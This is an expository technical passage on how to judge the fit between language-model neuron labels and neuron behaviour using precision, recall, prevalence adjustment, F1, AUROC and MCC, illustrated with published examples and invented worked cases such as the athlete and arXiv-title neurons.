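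The team trained all probes with balanced class weights, which increase the penalty for errors on the rarer group until both groups count equally. In the athlete data, where 20% of the examples are positive, one positive counts as much as four negatives. This lowers the threshold for predicting a positive, which raises recall and reduces precision.

The size of the shift follows from a formula that Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, uses to separate the evidence from the class ratio:

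$$\log \frac{p(C \mid a)}{p(\text{not } C \mid a)} = \log \frac{p(a \mid C)}{p(a \mid \text{not } C)} + \log \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $\pi$ is the prevalence, the share of examples that belong to the concept. The first term on the right measures how much more typical this activation is of athletes than of everyone else. The second reflects how common athletes are in the data. Balanced weights treat the two groups as equally large, which sets the second term to zero. A well-fitted probe then labels a token positive when its true chance of being an athlete exceeds $\pi$, which is 20% here. Without the weights, the threshold would be 50%.

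At some activation level, 30% of tokens might name the target kind of athlete. An unweighted probe would classify all the tokens at that level as negative, while a balanced one would classify them as positive, adding seven false positives for every three true ones. Gurnee and colleagues report that all their compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision. Those neurons did fire on unrelated phrases, but with balanced weights, the threshold alone could account for some of the gap between recall and precision.

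With a single neuron, the weights can do little more than move the threshold along a fixed ordering of the tokens, so the precision-recall curve stays the same and only the reported point on it changes. Researchers who want higher precision can raise the threshold afterwards without retraining.

### How prevalence changes precision

Even with the threshold fixed, a neuron's precision depends on how common the concept is in the test data. Let $f$ be the false positive rate, the share of tokens *outside* the concept on which the neuron fires. In a dataset of $n$ tokens, $\pi n$ belong to the concept and the neuron fires on a share $R$ of them, which gives $\pi R n$ true positives. The other $(1 - \pi)n$ tokens give $(1 - \pi) f n$ false positives. Therefore

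$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Recall is computed only from the positive examples and the false positive rate only from the negative ones, so changing the size of either group doesn't affect them. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, illustrate this by deleting a random half of the positive examples. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision drops because there are half as many true positives and just as many false positives.

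Take a neuron with $R = 0.90$ and $f = 0.02$, which sounds excellent. In a dataset where 20% of the tokens belong to the concept, its precision is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.180}{0.196} \approx 0.92.$$

In ordinary text, where the concept might cover 0.1% of tokens, it is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.00090}{0.02088} \approx 0.04.$$

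In a million tokens of ordinary text, the same neuron fires on 900 of the 1,000 tokens that belong to the concept and on 19,980 that don't.

The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \times \frac{R}{f}.$$

When a neuron fires, the odds that the concept applies are multiplied by $R/f$, which is 45 for this neuron. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 11 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only about 1 to 22. $R/f$ depends on the neuron and its threshold, while whoever assembled the data determines the starting odds.

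Gurnee and colleagues' datasets have far more positives than ordinary text does. On average, 11% of the examples are positive for a given language, 20% for a given sport and 50% for a person's gender. The proportion of positives, $\pi$, also affects comparisons between concepts, because labelling every example positive gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1 + \pi)$, which is 0.20 for a language and 0.67 for gender. An F1 of 0.70 would therefore be real evidence that a neuron detects French, but almost no evidence that a neuron detects gender.

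*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* recommends collecting enough positives and negatives to measure $R$ and $f$ well, then calculating precision for any prevalence of interest. This is better than building a test set with the natural prevalence, because at 0.1% even 10,000 examples would contain only about ten positives. Williams tried the calculation on artificial data. He measured a classifier on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then predicted its precision-recall curve for a test set with a tenth as many positives. The prediction closely matched the real curve.

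For rare concepts, though, tiny errors in $f$ change the precision a lot. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.90 requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. A few thousand negatives can't confirm a rate that low. If a neuron fires on none of 4,000 negatives, a rule of thumb (three divided by the number of examples) puts the 95% upper limit on $f$ at 0.00075. At that limit, the precision on ordinary text would be about 0.55, so a neuron with no false positives in the test could still be wrong nearly half the times it fires on ordinary text.

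The calculation can correct for a test set with too many positives, but it also assumes that $f$ is the same in ordinary text as in the test set. This rate is an average over every kind of negative, weighted by how common each kind is. The athlete data contains only names, so a rate measured on it gives no information about words like "stadium" or "playoffs".

### The arXiv title neuron

One neuron studied by Gurnee and colleagues shows how large the effect can be in practice. They were looking for a neuron that fires on the titles of scientific papers from the online archive arXiv. They took the beginnings of about 4,500 LaTeX documents and used the formatting commands to find the titles automatically. For negatives, they used random tokens from outside the titles.

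The best neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but when the team counted its raw activations, fewer than half were on titles and the rest were on section titles.

Both results can be right. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, with 100 in paper titles and 120 in section titles, and a neuron fires on all 220 of these and nothing else. Its precision for paper titles on this text is 100/220, or 0.45. A test set of 1,000 tokens with 26% positives, the average for the LaTeX data, would have 260 paper-title tokens and 740 random others. Section titles make up only 1.2% of the tokens outside paper titles, so about nine of the 740 negatives would come from section titles. The neuron's precision on the test set would be 260/269, or 0.97, and its F1 would be 0.98.

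The usual plot of the results also hides the problem. Researchers often draw one histogram of activations for the positives and another for the negatives, each scaled to the same total area. Nine high activations among 740 are barely visible in such a plot. Gurnee and colleagues discovered the section titles only by plotting raw counts and then reading the examples.

### Papers that swap the two words

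Precision and recall depend on which set researchers treat as the prediction and which as the truth. Gurnee and colleagues use the neuron to predict the concept, so precision is the share of firings that belong to the concept. Huang and colleagues instead use a written explanation, such as "years between 2000 and 2003", to predict when the neuron will fire. Their precision is the share of the concept's instances on which the neuron fires, and their recall is the share of firings that belong to the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same choice, but note that it is arbitrary and that definitions in the literature conflict.

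| Quantity | Name here and in Gurnee and colleagues | Name in Huang and colleagues and in Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that belong to the concept, $\lvert F \cap C\rvert / \lvert F\rvert$ | precision | recall |
| Share of the concept on which the neuron fires, $\lvert F \cap C\rvert / \lvert C\rvert$ | recall | precision |
| Neuron fires outside the concept | false positive | false negative (Huang and colleagues: Type II error) |
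| Neuron is silent on a member of the concept | false negative | false positive (Huang and colleagues: Type I error) |
| F1 and IoU | the same | the same |

For example, Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for a set of machine-written explanations. They define the two terms the other way around, so in this report's terms the recall is 0.64 and the precision is 0.50. A reader who missed the swap would conclude that the neurons fire on only half of what their explanations describe, when the larger problem is that about half of their firing is on other things.

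When reading an unfamiliar paper, it is safest to identify each metric by its denominator rather than its name. A common check is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. The denominator is the number of firings, so this check measures precision in the sense used here, at a high threshold, though Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall. It gives no information about members of the concept on which the neuron does not fire, because nobody looks at them.

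### Accuracy, AUROC and Matthews correlation

Papers on neurons report several other measures. The table shows some of them for the neuron from earlier, which has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02.

| Measure | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| IoU | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.98 |
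| Matthews correlation | 0.89 | 0.19 |

Accuracy, the share of all tokens that are true positives or true negatives, $(TP + TN)/n$, is close to useless for rare concepts. It rises as the neuron's precision collapses, because true negatives come to dominate the count. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a neuron that never fires has an accuracy of 0.999, which is higher than this neuron's.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random member of the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random non-member. This makes it a fair way to compare neurons before anyone has chosen a threshold. Prevalence doesn't affect it, so it can't show how often the neuron's firings are wrong on ordinary text. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced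 problems* (2018) gives the example of a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1%, for something that occurs once for every hundred negatives. Half of its detections are false alarms, even though its AUROC must be at least 0.99.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on prevalence, and many researchers prefer it for rare categories. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that it is generally better than AUROC. They show that it can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that for rarely active neurons, AUPRC, F1 and IoU could detect both labels that were too broad and ones that were too narrow, while accuracy could detect neither. AUROC could detect only one kind. It missed labels that were too narrow when the neuron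 was used to predict the concept, as here, and labels that were too broad when the concept was used to predict the neuron.

The disagreement is small because McDermott and colleagues are concerned with choosing between models, whereas a neuron's name is a claim about what its firings mean, which precision tests directly. But the area under either curve averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) suggests plotting both curves together and calculating precision for the prevalence expected in real use, and perhaps for several other values. For a neuron, that would show how accurate its name is in the test data and in ordinary text.

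The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the neuron fires and whether the concept applies:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer it because it is high only when the results are good for all four groups (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), whereas accuracy and F1 can be inflated on unbalanced data. Its main advantage for neurons is that random firing always scores about 0. If half the examples are positive and a neuron fires on a random half of them all, its F1 is about 0.50 but its MCC is about 0.

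However, MCC doesn't protect against an unrealistic prevalence. When true negatives vastly outnumber everything else, it approaches $\sqrt{PR}$, so it falls along with precision, as it does in the table. Like F1, it also treats false positives and false negatives alike. Gurnee and colleagues computed both MCC and F1 and got largely the same results. This suggests that their findings don't depend much on which of the two measures they used, but it isn't evidence that either score would be as high on ordinary text, because both came from the same artificial mixtures of examples.

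## Reading unequal precision and recall

A gap between precision and recall can indicate how a neuron's category differs from its label. Gurnee and colleagues explain that high recall with low precision suggests the neuron responds to something broader than the concept. For example, a neuron for all political text would score this way on the label "politician". High precision with low recall suggests the neuron responds to something narrower, as when someone labels a neuron for French nouns "French". Middling values on both can mean that the neuron responds to only some examples of the concept and also to some text outside it.

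Each pattern has other possible causes, and the scores alone can't separate them. The threshold is the easiest to rule out. If another threshold gives both high precision and high recall, the gap came from the threshold and not from the neuron's category. If the gap remains at every threshold, researchers have to read the errors.

### Two neurons for verbs

Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia 6.9B for a neuron that detects passive verbs and found neuron 8915 in layer 8 (L8.N8915), which has high recall and low precision. It fires on every passive verb, but also on adjacent adpositions (a class that includes prepositions like "by") and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, such as "written" in "the letter written by Ann".

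Some of this mismatch may come from the labels. Many grammarians would call "written" passive in that phrase too, and a label that included such participles would raise the neuron's precision. But no part of speech contains both participles and prepositions. The neuron might be responding to the passive construction as a whole, which often includes "by", though this is only a guess.

The choice of examples may also hide part of the mismatch. If the team drew its negative examples for passives only from verbs, as it did for tense, no preposition could count as a false positive, and the measured precision was too high.

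A search for verbs in general found L9.N7566, which has high precision and low recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives ("to write"). It doesn't fire on:

- passive verbs
- verbs that modify a noun as adjectives do ("a broken window")
- plural verbs at the root of a sentence ("they write")
- past participles in certain other grammatical roles

School grammar has no name for either neuron's category. It sorts words by part of speech, and then sorts verbs by properties such as tense, voice and number, one property at a time. L8.N8915's category includes words from more than one part of speech, while L9.N7566's excludes some verbs because of their voice, some for their number and others for their role in the sentence. Grammatical terms can describe each category only as a list with exceptions. Someone who writes such a list after seeing the errors can make it fit almost anything,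 so the list needs testing on new text.

The two neurons look almost complementary, since L9.N7566 leaves out the passives that L8.N8915 detects. Layer 9 reads the residual stream after layer 8 has written to it, so the later neuron may leave passives out because the earlier one has already marked them. One could test this by ablating L8.N8915 and checking whether L9.N7566 starts to fire on passives.

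*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found evidence that grammatical categories are relevant to language models. It identified the top 1% of units for each of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, which were grouped into 12 categories. Contrasts in the same category shared more units than contrasts in different categories. This was clearest for agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, and much weaker for ellipsis. But one unit in a Gemma model was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 contrasts, so a researcher who studied only one of those 52 might have named the unit after it.

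### When low precision means a mixture

A neuron with low precision may not match any broader category either. Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons did well on the probe's examples but also fire on many unrelated phrases. For example, the neuron that fires on "prime factors" also fires on the fragment "International Coven", and no sensible category contains both.

Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. For "social security", the team plotted three neurons from the same layer. Each one rarely fires on phrases that contain only one of the two words, but it does fire on other phrases, some of which activate it more strongly than "social security" does. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the team observed.

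This works because the neurons have different false positives. Suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 2 on "social security" and 3 on its own set of unrelated phrases. Raising the threshold on one neuron would remove "social security" before the unrelated phrases. But if the three sets don't overlap, the neurons' total activation is 6 on "social security" and at most 3 on anything else. Overlap should be rare. If each neuron fired on 1% of other phrases, independently of the other two neurons, all three would fire together on only one phrase in a million.

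Compound words suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so no two phrases need the same neuron at once. The label "social security" then fits the sum of the three neurons rather than any one of them. More than three may contribute, because the 50 best neurons in a layer all scored well on the compound-word test.

### Do the false positives have something in common?

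To tell a broader category from a mixture, researchers can collect the tokens outside the concept on which the neuron fires and look for a shared theme. They should sample from the whole range of activations above the threshold, since the strongest may all come from a single theme.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) automates a version of this test. For each neuron, it takes 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then labels each cluster, and PRISM measures how similar the five labels are, since dissimilar labels suggest that the neuron responds to more than one theme. OpenAI had described one neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

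The method ignores weaker activations, always makes five clusters, and can't label a pattern that is hard to put into words. In the human check, one co-author rated only six sets of clusters, though the ratings agreed well with the automatic scores. Researchers could apply the idea to low precision by clustering only the false positives.

People and language models can both find themes that aren't there. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2021 that found coherent patterns about as often in the top examples for random directions as in those for trained neurons. PRISM's control also suggests this. When its language model labelled random groups of sentences, the best of the five labels for each neuron had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.85 for real clusters. A shared theme is therefore stronger evidence if the same procedure finds one less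 often for random directions.

The opposite mistake is to call false positives unrelated because their common property has no label. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for the combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched each neuron in an image classifier. One neuron's best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures of all three contain vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for rails, so the formula looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts.

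They also studied a small model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One neuron's formula included "eating", "sitting" and "sleeping" in the second sentence. These are quite different activities, but in the training data, such words often went with particular answers. Words may be related by what they help the model predict, so it is worth checking which outputs the neuron makes more likely before calling its false positives unrelated.

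Both broader categories and mixtures seem to be common. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the image neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired on at least some unrelated ones. One neuron whose best single label was "bullring" detected sports fields in general, except football fields. For language, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and others in which neurons in a small model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. These figures depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a pattern or a meaningful combination. The formulas of up to ten labels also left most of the image neurons' behaviour unexplained, with an average IoU of only 0.099.

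### When low recall means several neurons

A neuron with high precision and low recall may be narrower than its label. In Mu and Andreas's sample, 10 of the 88 meaningful neurons were of this kind, including one with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

But other neurons may cover the rest of the concept. Suppose a model has one neuron for each of the five kinds of athlete in Gurnee and colleagues' data, and each fires on all the players of its sport and nobody else. For the label "athlete", each neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of only 0.20, but together the five neurons cover the whole concept.

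Some concepts seem more likely than others to be spread out in this way. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes work on older translation models in which small, fixed classes such as articles and months of the year depended on few neurons, while open-ended classes such as nouns were spread over many. Low recall for "noun" is therefore less surprising than low recall for "month", and is weaker evidence that the model's categories are unusual.

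Researchers can look for the missing neurons by repeating the search with the members that the original neuron missed as the only positives. If another neuron detects most of them, the concept is probably a union. If the search finds nothing, the model may lack single neurons for those members.

A combination of features, such as "living female soccer player", gives the opposite scores. A neuron for soccer fires on every such player, so its recall for the combination is high. It also fires on men and on players who have died, so its precision is low.

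Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates these cases using coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes give 16 possible objects. If all 16 are equally common and each neuron is either on or off, how the network represents the objects determines the scores for the labels "red" and "red circle".

| How the network represents the objects | Neurons | Precision and recall for "red" | Precision and recall for "red circle" |
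|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | 1.00 and 0.25 (the red-circle neuron) | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| One neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.25 and 1.00 (the red neuron) |
| A different on-off pattern of four neurons for each object | 4 | 0.25 and 0.50 (any neuron, if the patterns are evenly scattered) | 0.125 and 1.00 (any neuron that is on for it) |

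In the top row, a probe could detect red by adding up the four neurons for red objects, but Olah argues that such a network has no "red" feature. A probe with several neurons can therefore succeed on a label that matches no feature in the model. Composition and superposition, shown in the other two rows, are easy to confuse because in both, individual neurons have perfect recall and low precision for "red circle", and adding more neurons helps.

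### The co-activation check

Gurnee and colleagues suggest counting how many of the neurons a k-sparse probe selects fire on each member of the concept. In a union, only one neuron should fire on each athlete, because most athletes play one sport. In superposition, several should fire on every athlete, because the model needs the combination to identify the concept.

The check can't distinguish superposition from composition. On text about a living female soccer player, the neurons for living people, women and soccer all fire together, just as three superposed neurons would. It can help to look at the other text each neuron fires on. For the soccer neuron, that text should all involve soccer, while for a superposed neuron it should have no common theme.

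Even this assumes all the relevant neurons are in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues think models almost certainly use composition and superposition across several layers, which a probe on a single layer can't detect. They leave that problem to future work. The count is also harder to interpret when the parts of a union overlap. Someone who is both an actor and a singer could activate two neurons for "performer" without any superposition.

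### When both numbers are middling

A neuron with middling precision and recall may respond to a clear category whose boundary differs from the label's, or it may respond only weakly to the concept. Splitting the examples into smaller groups can show which is the case, as in this invented test of two neurons on the label "verb".

| Group | Tokens | Neuron A fires | Neuron B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
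| Infinitives | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| Past-tense verbs | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| Passive verbs | 400 | 0 | 240 |
| Nouns made from verbs ("arrival") | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| Other words | 1,600 | 0 | 320 |

Both neurons have a precision and a recall of 0.60. Neuron A fires on all of some groups and none of the others, so it has a sharp boundary in an unfamiliar place. Neuron B fires on 60% of every kind of verb and 20% of everything else, so it carries some information about verbs but has no clear boundary. In real data, the difference would be less clear, and researchers can only find a boundary if their groups follow it. A neuron that fires on part of a concept and on something unrelated would also look like Neuron A, so researchers also need to check whether the false positives share a theme.

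Categories that cross familiar boundaries also turn up in models of code. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the sets of neurons linked to the constructs in 14,196 pairs of programming constructs. The overlaps recovered several groups that programmers would recognise, such as exceptions, warnings and built-in functions, but not the basic grammatical distinction between statements and expressions. The strongest overlaps across groups were between a statement and the built-in function that does the same job, such as Python's delete statement and its "delattr" function. Those two also have similar names, so shared spelling could explain part of the overlap. If function explains the rest, the neurons would still match a human way of grouping constructs, by what they do instead of by their grammar.

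### How model size changes the fit

How well a label matches a neuron can depend on the model's size. A small model might have one neuron that fires on exactly the tokens in capital letters, which would match the label ALL_CAPS perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model might instead have separate neurons for different kinds of all-caps text, such as abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet.

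Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens in capitals, of which 600 are abbreviations, 300 are constants and 100 are shouting. If each of the larger model's neurons detects its own kind perfectly, the best single neuron for ALL_CAPS has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.60. Its F1 is 0.75, compared with 1 for the small model's neuron, even though the larger model makes finer distinctions.

The ALL_CAPS split is hypothetical, but splitting of this kind would help explain an uneven result. Across the seven Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer neurons to detect programming languages and facts about people. The number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons, which splitting could explain. For facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models learn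 features roughly in order of usefulness, so only larger models have neurons to spare for rarer ones. A label can therefore fit a larger model better or worse, depending on the concept.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives more recent evidence that some neurons become more specialised. It studied "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in independently trained models. The larger the Pythia model, the more these neurons' firing was concentrated on specialised kinds of text, while other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models saw the same data, so greater exposure to specialised text can't explain this shift. The result is consistent with splitting, but it describes whole populations and doesn't show that one broad neuron became several narrow ones. Gurnee and colleagues propose testing this more directly by predicting a broad neuron's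 activation from the sum of a few narrower ones.

### From pattern to next check

Researchers should apply this table after trying other thresholds and recalculating precision for a realistic prevalence.

| Scores | What the errors look like | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall, low precision | False positives share a theme | A broader category, or one part of a composition | Rename the neuron after the theme and measure it on new text; see whether other neurons supply the missing conditions |
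| High recall, low precision | False positives are unrelated | A polysemantic neuron, possibly in superposition | Add neurons from the same layer and see whether their sum isolates the concept |
| High recall, low precision | False positives arguably belong to the concept | Labels that are too strict | Relabel a sample by hand and recalculate |
| High precision, low recall | Misses form a recognisable group | A narrower category, or one part of a union | Search again with the missed members as positives, then check co-activation |
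| High precision, low recall | Misses are scattered | A concept spread over many neurons | Increase $k$ and see how quickly recall rises |
| Middling on both | The neuron fires on nearly all of some groups and almost none of others | A different boundary, or a mixture | Look for a theme in the false positives, then test the new boundary on fresh text |
| Middling on both | The neuron fires on part of every group | A weak response to the concept | Compare its score with those of random neurons |
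| High in a small model, low recall in a larger one | Each of several neurons covers a different part of the concept | Splitting with scale | Predict the broad neuron's activation from the sum of the narrower ones |

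## Checking a neuron on ordinary text: the athlete neurons that were sport neurons

A neuron can do well on labelled examples and still have the wrong name, because the examples may leave out most of what makes it fire. Gurnee and colleagues used one-neuron probes to find athlete neurons, which fired on the names of players of particular sports, such as basketball or baseball. They then computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the model's vocabulary. All but one responded to words about their sport in general, including the players' names. The exception was the neuron for ice hockey players, which seems to respond to Canada.

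### Why the probe missed it

Every negative example in the athlete data was the name of someone who played another sport, so the probe couldn't distinguish a neuron for basketball players from one for basketball in general. More data of the same kind or a held-out test set wouldn't have helped, because both would have contained only athletes' names.

The hockey neuron went wrong in a different way. Many professional ice hockey players are Canadian, and far fewer players of the other four sports are. Suppose that half the hockey players in the data were Canadian, and 2% of the other athletes. A neuron that fired on exactly the Canadians would fire on 500 of the 1,000 hockey names and 80 of the 4,000 others, giving a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.50. "Canadian" is a separate category that overlaps with hockey in this data, although scores like these usually suggest a narrower category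 within hockey, such as the players in one league. To separate the two, the data would need plenty of Swedish and Russian hockey players and Canadians who play other sports.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe one neuron, first on a dataset like the athlete data and then on a million tokens of ordinary text.

| Text | Tokens | Tokens on which the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
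| Athlete data: basketball players' surnames | 1,000 | 900 |
| Athlete data: other athletes' surnames | 4,000 | 40 |
| Ordinary text: basketball players' names | 1,000 | 900 |
| Ordinary text: other basketball words | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| Ordinary text: everything else | 990,000 | 900 |

On the athlete data, the neuron has a precision of 900/940, or 0.96, and a recall of 0.90. In ordinary text it fires 9,000 times, but only 900 of them are on players' names. If we label it a "basketball player" neuron, its precision there is therefore 0.10, and its recall is still 0.90. If we label it a "basketball" neuron, its precision is 8,100/9,000, or 0.90, and its recall is 8,100/10,000, or 0.81. Changing the label raises F1 from 0.18 to 0.85.

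Adjusting the first precision for a prevalence of 0.1%, using the formula given earlier, gives about 0.08, which is close to the true 0.10. The calculation takes the neuron's false positive rate on the athlete data, 40/4,000 or 1%, and assumes that the neuron fires at that rate on everything that isn't a basketball player. In fact, it fires on 80% of the other basketball words and on less than 0.1% of the rest. The low adjusted precision correctly indicates that the name "basketball player" is a bad fit, but someone has to read the false positives to find a better one.

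### Reading the strongest examples

The quickest way to check a neuron on ordinary text is to read the passages that activate it most strongly. The pattern these passages seem to share can depend heavily on where the text came from.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018. For each unit they studied, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described past events, while those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each of these collections alone would have suggested a clear name for the unit, but the three names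 would have been unrelated. On average, the researchers found 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also drew random directions through BERT's vector space and read the sentences furthest along each one. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of these sets, compared with 80% for the real neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. The researchers attribute this to BERT placing each dataset in its own region of the space and sentences with similar meanings close together. The sentences furthest along *any* direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a shared theme, even if the direction as a whole has no meaning.

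This result is weaker evidence against MLP neurons matching human concepts than it might seem, because the units in the BERT study weren't MLP neurons. They were coordinates of the model's final vector for a marker at the start of each sentence. These coordinates don't form a privileged basis, so, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, we should expect them to be polysemantic anyway.

MLP neurons can still mislead in the same way. A search of 300 million tokens found the varied phrases, described earlier, that activate Gurnee and colleagues' "prime factors" neuron. But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Adding more text made the top examples less representative because a larger search finds more of whatever activates the neuron most strongly.

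Varied text helps somewhat. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a consistent pattern in a neuron's top examples is stronger evidence when those examples come from several sources, as the paper's did. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Averaging over each token

Gurnee and colleagues consider token averages slightly more robust than top examples. If $T_v$ is the set of places where token $v$ occurs in a large body of text, the neuron's average on that token is

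$$\bar a(v) = \frac{1}{|T_v|} \sum_{t \in T_v} a(t).$$

Sorting the vocabulary by this average gives a list of words that reflects all of the neuron's activity, including the weak and moderate activations that top examples leave out. A list headed by "rebound", "NBA" and "playoffs" would clearly show that a neuron isn't limited to players' names.

The average discards context, however, so it can't distinguish a neuron for basketball *words* from a neuron for basketball *passages*. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on every token of every passage about basketball and 0 elsewhere. If 90% of the occurrences of "rebound" and 1% of the occurrences of "the" are in such passages, the neuron's average activation is 3.6 on "rebound" and 0.04 on "the". The sorted list would contain only basketball vocabulary, though the neuron fires just as strongly on "the" as on "rebound" whenever the topic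 is basketball. Token averages therefore can't show which kind of neuron the sport neurons are.

### Sampling across the range of activations

Another option is to pick firings at random from all those above the threshold and read each one in context. The share that fits a label estimates the neuron's precision for that label. A hundred random firings of the invented basketball neuron from the worked example would include about 10 players' names, 80 other basketball words and 10 unrelated tokens.

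Random samples can miss rare uses. If one firing in a thousand is on something unexpected, a sample of 100 firings has about a 90% chance of missing it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest reading the strongest examples within text where the neuron shouldn't fire, such as English legal documents for a French neuron. The strongest examples are much more useful here than for choosing a name, because even one strong activation in the wrong kind of text is informative.

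Neither method estimates recall, for which someone has to label members of the concept without looking at the neuron first.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a pattern seen in one body of text holds in others. They sorted sentences into five bands by how strongly each sentence activated a unit, then counted common words in each band. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily from band to band for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. It did so in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is more than chance would produce, so some of BERT's directions do have a stable relationship to particular words, but most of the patterns were specific to one source.

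### Matched contrasts

Resolving the remaining ambiguities requires text written or selected to distinguish between particular explanations. For the basketball neuron, it is important to compare text that names players but isn't about sport with text about basketball that doesn't name a player.

| Text | Neuron for players | Neuron for basketball words | Neuron for basketball passages |
|---|---|---|---|
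| A player's name in a match report | fires | fires | fires |
| The same name in a story about a house sale | fires | fires | silent |
| "Rebound" in a report that names no player | silent | fires | fires |
| "The" in a match report | silent | silent | fires |

Each kind of neuron has a different pattern across the four rows. Matched contrasts are the strongest check on what makes a neuron fire because they vary one thing at a time. But, as with choosing negatives for a probe, someone has to think of the right alternative first. A researcher worried about players and teams probably wouldn't have included Canadian politicians in the test for the hockey neuron. Token averages revealed the link to Canada without anyone having to suggest it, so it makes sense to use token averages to generate explanations and matched contrasts to choose between those explanations.

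### Looking at the words a neuron makes likely

All these checks concern a neuron's input. Researchers can also calculate which next tokens a neuron directly makes more or less likely. If $w_{out}$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then

$$\text{direct effect on the scores} = W_U\, w_{out}$$

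for each unit of activation, ignoring the normalisation that most models apply just before this step. The calculation uses only the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on any choice of text.

Gurnee and colleagues examined how neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence affect the prediction of the next token. As expected, these neurons make most capitalised tokens more likely and most lowercase ones less likely. But the lowercase tokens they boost most are words like "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help predict web addresses, where a full stop often comes before a name. Among capitalised tokens, they boost sentence openers such as "However" and suppress proper nouns and chemical symbols. "End of sentence" is a reasonable name for what makes these neurons fire, but it doesn't fully describe their effect on the next token.

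The calculation leaves out effects that pass through later layers, which may be most of what an early neuron does. It also wouldn't have helped much with the athlete neurons, because a neuron for basketball players and one for basketball in general would probably both make "NBA" more likely.

### Neurons for a whole kind of text

A context neuron fires on most tokens in a certain kind of text, such as French or Go code. Gurnee and colleagues expected context neurons to be likely to be monosemantic. The language of a passage helps predict nearly every token, so interference from other features would hurt many predictions. The model also has to infer the language from many small pieces of evidence, so the feature has no sharp boundary between present and absent, which makes it harder to store in superposition.

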